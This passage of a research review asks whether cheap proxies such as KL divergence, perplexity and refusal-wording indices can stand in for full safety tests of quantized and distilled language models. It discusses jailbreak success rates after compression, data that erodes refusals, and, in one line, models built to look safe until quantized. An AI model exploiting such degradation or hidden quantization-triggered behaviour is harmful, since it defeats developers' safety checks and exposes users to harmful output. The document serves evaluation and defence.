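| Questions about events after training refused (higher is better) | 24.5% | 8.2% |

Toxicity rose much more with reinforcement learning (to 31.4%) and fine-tuning (to 41.9%) than with distillation. KL divergence from the chat model did not reflect this difference. On the toxicity prompts, it was 357 for a distilled model and 346 for one trained by reinforcement learning. Both values are large partly because they add up differences over long reasoning texts. The comparison is rough because each KL value comes from a single model, while the toxicity scores are averages over several.

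A match with the teacher is much better evidence when the developer measures it on harmful prompts. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) used a small model paired with a guard model as the teacher. The guard model replaces unsafe replies with a refusal. They trained a short sequence of vectors, placed before each request, to make the small model imitate the pair. This made the small model safer on harmful prompts it had not trained on. As with quantized copies, a small total variation over complete replies limits the difference in safety between student and teacher. Alfarra and colleagues also derive a looser limit from KL divergence. A KL of 0.02 nats over complete replies guarantees only that the two harm rates are within 10 percentage points of each other. Both guarantees cover only the prompts on which the developer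 measured the distance.

### Carrying a proxy over from quantization

A proxy validated on quantized models should not be used on distilled ones without new evidence, because the rounding error from quantization and the further training in distillation change a model in different ways.

Kadadekar's index of refusal wording would give a high-risk score to a student model that learned to refuse in its teacher's words, even if the student had become safer, as two of Zhang's student models did. Pooling quantized and distilled models to validate such an index would not fix this problem, and could produce a false relationship that only reflects differences between the two classes.

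Refusal tests transfer best to distilled models because they measure refusals directly. The same formulas give the number of prompts needed for a given precision, but the developer has to choose the reference model again and test more than one prompt format. The reference model's full safety results also provide some evidence about a quantized copy, whereas a distilled model may have no comparable results to draw on.

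Distillation is too broad to be a single class. Zhang's student models were trained to copy refusals, Budathoki's were trained on harmless instructions, and Kini's were trained to reason. A narrower class might be logit-based distillation on harmless instructions, within one model family and with chat markers. Budathoki and colleagues tested only three teacher–student pairs of that kind.

A trial-level dataset would need many such teacher-student pairs from separate model families, with teachers whose safety varies over a realistic range. For each pair, researchers would measure the safety outcome before and after distillation by labelling the student's full replies to harmful prompts independently of the proxy. They would also train a control student on the same prompts with answers from another source, to separate the teacher's influence from the effect of further training.

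Each pair would also need several training runs. Dang's three runs with the same models gave destructive choices in 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% of trials, a standard deviation of 25.6 points. An average of three such runs has a standard error of about 15 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 26 runs. If the true effects varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single run per pair would have a reliability of 100 / (100 + 655), or 0.13, and even a perfect proxy would predict the measured results poorly. Results for Zhang's Gemma student varied far less, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so researchers should first do a few pilot runs to estimate how many each pair needs. Dang's whole study took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, which suggests that a dataset of this kind is feasible for small models.

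## Using a proxy to approve or reject a compressed model

A developer can use a proxy to reject bad checkpoints, to decide which checkpoints to test first, or to skip full safety testing. A proxy that is good enough for one of these uses may be dangerous in another, because its mistakes have different consequences in each.

### Three uses of the same result

Suppose a developer has 100 checkpoints, 10 of which have lost more refusals than the developer would accept. A proxy flags 80% of the unsafe checkpoints and 20% of the sound ones. These invented figures give the following table:

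| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

To use the proxy for rejection, the developer discards the 26 flagged checkpoints and fully tests the other 74. If those tests are accurate, no unsafe checkpoint reaches users. The developer also discards 18 safe checkpoints, which matters little if another compression setting would work as well.

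A weaker proxy is enough for choosing the order of testing. With the proxy's order, eight of the first 26 tests would find an unsafe checkpoint, compared with two or three in a random order. The proxy's mistakes only cause delay, since every checkpoint still gets a full test.

Waiving tests for checkpoints that the proxy passes saves the most work. The developer tests the 26 flagged checkpoints, finds 8 unsafe and 18 sound, and releases the other 74 untested, including two unsafe ones. The test results would be the same if 12 of those 74 were unsafe, even though the proxy would then have caught only 8 of 20 unsafe checkpoints instead of 8 of 10. The developer can tell these two cases apart only by testing checkpoints that the proxy passed.

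To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of passed checkpoints are unsafe, the developer would need to fully test about 300 independent passed checkpoints and find them all safe. The share of passed checkpoints that are unsafe also depends on how common unsafe checkpoints are overall. If a new compression method made 30 in 100 unsafe and the proxy worked as well as before, 6 of the 62 passed checkpoints (9.7%) would be unsafe, about the same share as if the developer had released all of the original 100 without a proxy.

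### Accept, reject or test

A rule with two thresholds combines these uses. It accepts checkpoints with a very small change in the proxy, rejects those with a very large one, and sends the rest for full testing. In *Predict Before You Deploy*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried such a rule on quantized models that control robots. In a full test, the model attempts a task many times on a real or simulated robot. To compute the proxy, which needs no robot, the researchers give the original and quantized models the same recorded observations and average the absolute difference between the movements they choose.

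The thresholds came from full tests of six copies of a model called Cosmos Policy. A copy counted as acceptable if its success rate fell by at most 1 percentage point. It counted as degraded if the rate fell by at least 2 points and by more than twice the standard error. Any other copy was unresolved. The limit for accepting a new copy was set at 0.022, the largest difference in movements among the acceptable copies. The limit for rejecting one was set at 0.097, the smallest difference among the degraded copies.

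The researchers then applied the rule to 20 new copies before seeing how well they performed. It accepted eight, rejected six and deferred six. The original succeeded in 97 of 100 attempts, the accepted copies in 96 to 98, and the rejected copies in none, so all 14 decisions were right. Among the six deferred copies, three were acceptable, two were unresolved and one had lost 33 points. With a second model, the rule accepted or rejected seven of eight new copies, all correctly.

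These results are good, but they support the acceptances less strongly than the rule as a whole. Thirteen correct acceptances are compatible with a true error rate of up to 21%, even if copies of the same model are treated as independent. A rule that accepted every copy with at least 4 bits per weight and rejected the rest would also have accepted no degraded copies, though it would have rejected five good ones. With 100 attempts per copy, a measured loss of 1 point could mean a true loss of about 5.

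The thresholds also apply to only one model. A 3-bit copy of another robot model, Fast-WAM, lost 5.4 points with a difference in movements of 0.015, while a 3-bit copy of Cosmos lost only 0.5 points with a larger difference, 0.018. A developer therefore has to test several compressed copies of each new model in full before using the rule on it.

### Why task failure is easier to predict than lost refusals

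The proxy in the robot study measures the robot's movements, which also determine whether the robot succeeds. The recordings come from the kind of task the robot has to perform and contain no harmful instructions. The closest equivalent for refusals would be a distance measured on harmful prompts, which nobody appears to have validated.

Large errors in movement also tend to make a robot miss its target, whereas a change in a language model's probabilities can strengthen refusals as easily as weaken them. The rule requires every acceptable copy to lie closer to the original than every degraded one. Kaya's results for Qwen2.5-3B seem to violate this requirement, since the 4-bit copy furthest from the original showed no measurable increase in harm, while three closer copies did. If the furthest copy counted as acceptable, the limit for accepting would lie above the limit for rejecting. Xu,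 Guo and colleagues designed the rule to defer every copy in that situation, which is safe but saves no tests.

An average can also hide the errors that matter. The researchers note that two copies with the same average difference may make their errors at different moments, and that an error made while gripping an object may matter more than one made while reaching for it. The first few tokens of a reply are similarly important for refusals.

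A developer could still use a three-way rule for refusals, with a surrogate threshold effect as the limit for accepting a compressed model. But the evidence for it would have to come from safety tests.

### When developers optimise the proxy

A proxy's validated relationship to alignment can fail once developers use its scores to select checkpoints. Suppose a developer makes 20 copies of a model, each with a true refusal flip rate of 10%, and tests each on 20 prompts that the reference model refuses. Each copy has a 12% chance of keeping all 20 refusals. If the copies' errors are independent, at least one copy has a 93% chance of getting a perfect score. A developer who releases that copy because of its score has learned almost nothing about it. Retesting it on new prompts would probably reveal flipped refusals.

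Building the compression method around the proxy carries a greater risk, because the method can reduce the error that the proxy measures and leave the rest. Most methods already minimise some distance from the original model. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, changed the objective to protect safety training, an approach known as alignment-aware quantization. Their method, CAQ, uses both the chat model and the base model from which its developer trained it. It minimises

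loss = KL(chat model ‖ compressed model) − α × KL(base model ‖ compressed model)

The first term pulls the compressed model toward the chat model on the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability. The second pushes it away from the base model on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most. The main experiments set α to 0.75. The calibration data are 128 samples of Wikipedia text, with no harmful prompts.

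If the restriction to 500 tokens is left out, the loss gives each token a weight of

(chat model's probability) − 0.75 × (base model's probability)

Suppose the chat model gives "Sorry" a probability of 60% and the base model gives it 10%. The weight is 0.60 − 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.525. If both models gave it 60%, the weight would be only 0.15. The method therefore gives the most weight to preserving what later training, including safety training, changed.

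The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with weights and activations at 4 bits. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test on which higher scores are better.

| Method | Perplexity | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 7.23 | 62.6 |
| Simple rounding | 118.39 | 37.5 |
| GPTQ | 60.80 | 36.6 |
| DuQuant | 9.22 | 51.6 |
| QuaRot | 8.81 | 54.8 |
| SpinQuant | 8.57 | 54.9 |
| OSTQuant | 8.29 | 57.5 |
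| CAQ | 8.41 | 60.1 |

Among the six older methods, lower perplexity goes with higher safety almost perfectly (a rank correlation of −0.94), although Wee and colleagues conclude that the two are decoupled. A developer who had validated perplexity on those six would have expected CAQ to get a safety score of about 56. CAQ's new objective broke the relationship, and the model was safer than its perplexity predicted. A method that pursued low perplexity at the expense of refusals could produce a model that is less safe than predicted.

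CAQ is also the best reply to the worry about optimisation. If an objective acts on what causes the safe behaviour, improving the proxy can improve the outcome too. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. The researchers tried five values of α, which gave SafetyBench scores from 58.1 to 60.1, and used the best one for their main result. All five beat OSTQuant, the method CAQ builds on, so some of the gain is probably real. On Qwen2-7B, the gain over OSTQuant was only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

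SafetyBench is itself a proxy, because it tests whether a model can pick out the safe answer, not whether it refuses. Wee and colleagues justify using it by saying that its scores correlate with safe replies, but that correlation does not show that changes in one predict changes in the other. They also tested Qwen2-7B on harmful requests from AdvBench and report that the CAQ version resisted them best.

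The objective also has a mathematical flaw. With α at 1 and all tokens included, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the compressed model gives less probability to tokens that the base model prefers more than the chat model does. The paper's appendix incorrectly states that an exact copy of the chat model minimises the loss in this case. The lack of a minimum is probably why perplexity rose to 69,031 in that version. With the restriction to 500 tokens, perplexity stayed at 8.43.

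A low loss is poor evidence that a CAQ copy is safe, because CAQ optimises that loss. The developer needs a measure that CAQ did not optimise, validated again on copies made with CAQ.

### When the method or its data change

The same quantization method can give very different results with different data. Chen and colleagues, who developed the repair method Q-resafe, quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat to 4 bits with three methods that also train the model. Each method used ten examples of one kind: ordinary conversations, harmless instructions with replies that encourage obedience, or harmful requests with harmful answers. The original model's attack success rate was 0.3%. The copies' rates were:

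| Method | Ordinary conversations | Examples encouraging obedience | Harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

Every cell in the table describes a 4-bit copy of the same model. A developer would have had little warning from quality scores, since LLM-QAT scored 6.71 on a test of conversation and the original scored 6.65. "4-bit LLM-QAT copies" is too broad a compression class, because a developer who validates a proxy on copies made with ordinary conversations has no evidence about copies made with other data. Even the harmless examples in the second column did great damage. The calibration data matter less directly for methods such as AWQ, which use them only to decide how to round.

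Q-resafe is further evidence that a good objective can improve the outcome. It has the original and quantized models answer the same prompts, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's replies. To protect quality, it updates only the weights that matter most for those replies, by default the top 60%. Training on general instructions reduced the attack success rate to 2.4% for a QLoRA copy and 1.6% for an LLM-QAT copy. In a separate test, updating only the top 20% was much less effective, leaving the rate at 13.9%.

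The repair trains a copy on the original's replies, which also pulls its wording and probabilities toward the original's. KL divergence and Kadadekar's index of refusal wording would therefore probably improve even where the copy's safety did not, so thresholds set on unrepaired copies would need checking again.

Attackers can build a model that looks safe until someone quantizes it, so a rule validated on ordinary models does not protect against a hostile supplier.

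### Random audits

Before a developer adopts an approval rule, every past checkpoint has both a proxy value and a safety result, but afterwards only those the rule sends for testing have both. Schultzberg points out that the relationship between proxy and safety can then weaken among approved changes without affecting the results of the remaining tests. He proposes fully testing a random share of the changes that the rule would have approved. Testing a share of the rejected ones as well would show how many good changes the rule discards.

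The developer has to choose which checkpoints to audit at random. If it audits only those that look suspicious, the results provide little information about the others, which are the ones the rule is supposed to judge correctly.

How many checkpoints to audit depends on the failure rate the developer wants to detect. Suppose the rule approves 300 checkpoints a year and 5% of them have become unsafe. Auditing 30 at random gives a 79% chance of finding at least one unsafe checkpoint, while auditing 9 gives a 37% chance. A developer with only 13 checkpoints would have a 49% chance of finding one even if it tested them all. Small developers would have to pool their audits or keep testing every checkpoint.

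### The European Union's code of practice

European rules already allow some developers to rely on cheaper tests. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission announced that it would begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

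The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. That part applies only to the most advanced models, so it does not cover most of the small models in compression studies. Its provisions are still a useful test case because they specify when a developer may rely on an earlier model's results.

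Between full assessments, signatories run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated ones, at trigger points that they choose and justify. Depending on the results, they widen the assessment or repeat it in full. They use the lighter evaluations to decide when to test more, which demands less of a proxy than using it to approve or reject a model.

The code relaxes more requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The signatory need not hire independent external evaluators for the model, give outside researchers free access to it for monitoring, update its report every six months or publish a summary of that report, but must justify the classification to the AI Office. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have passed a full assessment. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and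 have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The glossary explains that in comparisons of this kind "all references to 'model' refer to a single model version". A signatory could therefore compare a 4-bit copy with its own 16-bit original. The table applies the code's three conditions to a copy that has kept its knowledge but lost many refusals:

| Condition | Would the copy meet it? |
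|---|---|
| Signatories "do not reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" | Probably, if the original's scenarios already include the same misuse |
| Scores on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities are "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's | Yes, because compression seldom adds capabilities |
| There are "no known differences in the model's capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that could foreseeably raise the risk materially | Only if nobody has measured its refusals, or if the loss does not matter |

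The benchmark condition treats capability as a surrogate for risk. By the Prentice criteria, this works only if compression cannot raise risk while capability stays the same, and losing refusals is an obvious way it could. Trial-level surrogacy also requires evidence from past models that changes in these benchmark scores predict changes in risk, which the code does not require.

Whether capability scores are a reasonable proxy depends on why the original model's risk was acceptable. If it was acceptable even with all refusals removed, because the model knew too little to be dangerous, a compressed copy that knows no more should be acceptable too, and capability scores are a reasonable proxy. If it was acceptable because the model refused dangerous requests, compression could weaken those refusals, and capability scores don't measure that.

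The third condition could cover that gap, but the word "known" weakens it, because a developer who never tests refusals won't know of any difference. A stricter reading would require the signatory to measure refusals in the copy and rule out a material loss, as in a non-inferiority test. Two things support this reading: developers can foresee the problem, since enough studies have found that quantization can weaken refusals, and the code separately requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. The code would be clearer if it stated this requirement explicitly.

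### Designing a validation study

A study meant to justify waiving safety tests should first define which compressed models it covers and what decision it would support. For example, the decision might be whether to approve 4-bit copies of chat models, made with specified methods and calibration data, without full safety tests. Distilled models would need a separate study.

The number of independent models limits what the study can establish. The table gives the number of models with approved copies that it would need, if no approved copy of any of them turned out to be unsafe:

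| Highest tolerable share of models with a wrong approval | Models needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The last figure probably exceeds the number of open chat models with separately developed safety training. A developer who wants an error rate below 1% would have to keep testing or find strong evidence of another kind.

A feasible study might use 60 models, 20 to set the thresholds and 40 to test them. Researchers would make four compressed copies of each model, two with methods used to set the thresholds and two with methods held back for testing. Success on the held-out methods would be some evidence that the rule can work on new compression methods. The researchers should keep copies with poor quality scores in the study, but also report results separately for copies good enough to release.

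Before testing, researchers should choose the safety outcome and the largest acceptable loss. If that loss is 3 percentage points in the refusal rate, and the original and compressed models' answers differ on 10% of prompts, each compressed copy would need about 690 test prompts. The most dangerous requests need a separate limit on lost refusals. The test prompts must differ from those in the proxy, and people should label a sample of replies from both models to check the judge. If the proxy approves a copy whose test results cannot rule out an unacceptable loss, researchers should count that approval as a failure, because the proxy is meant to replace a test that would have flagged the copy.

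The researchers should then freeze the thresholds and record every decision before running the safety tests, as Xu, Guo and colleagues did with their robots. They should count results by model instead of by copy, so that approving one unsafe copy makes the whole model a failure. They should also test simpler rules on the same checkpoints, including a rule based only on bit width and a short refusal test that uses as much compute as the proxy.

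Including the originals, this design has 300 checkpoints. Running the 1,894 prompts from the cache study on each would produce about 568,000 replies, less than twice the number that Prasad and Pal collected for their study of sampling temperature.
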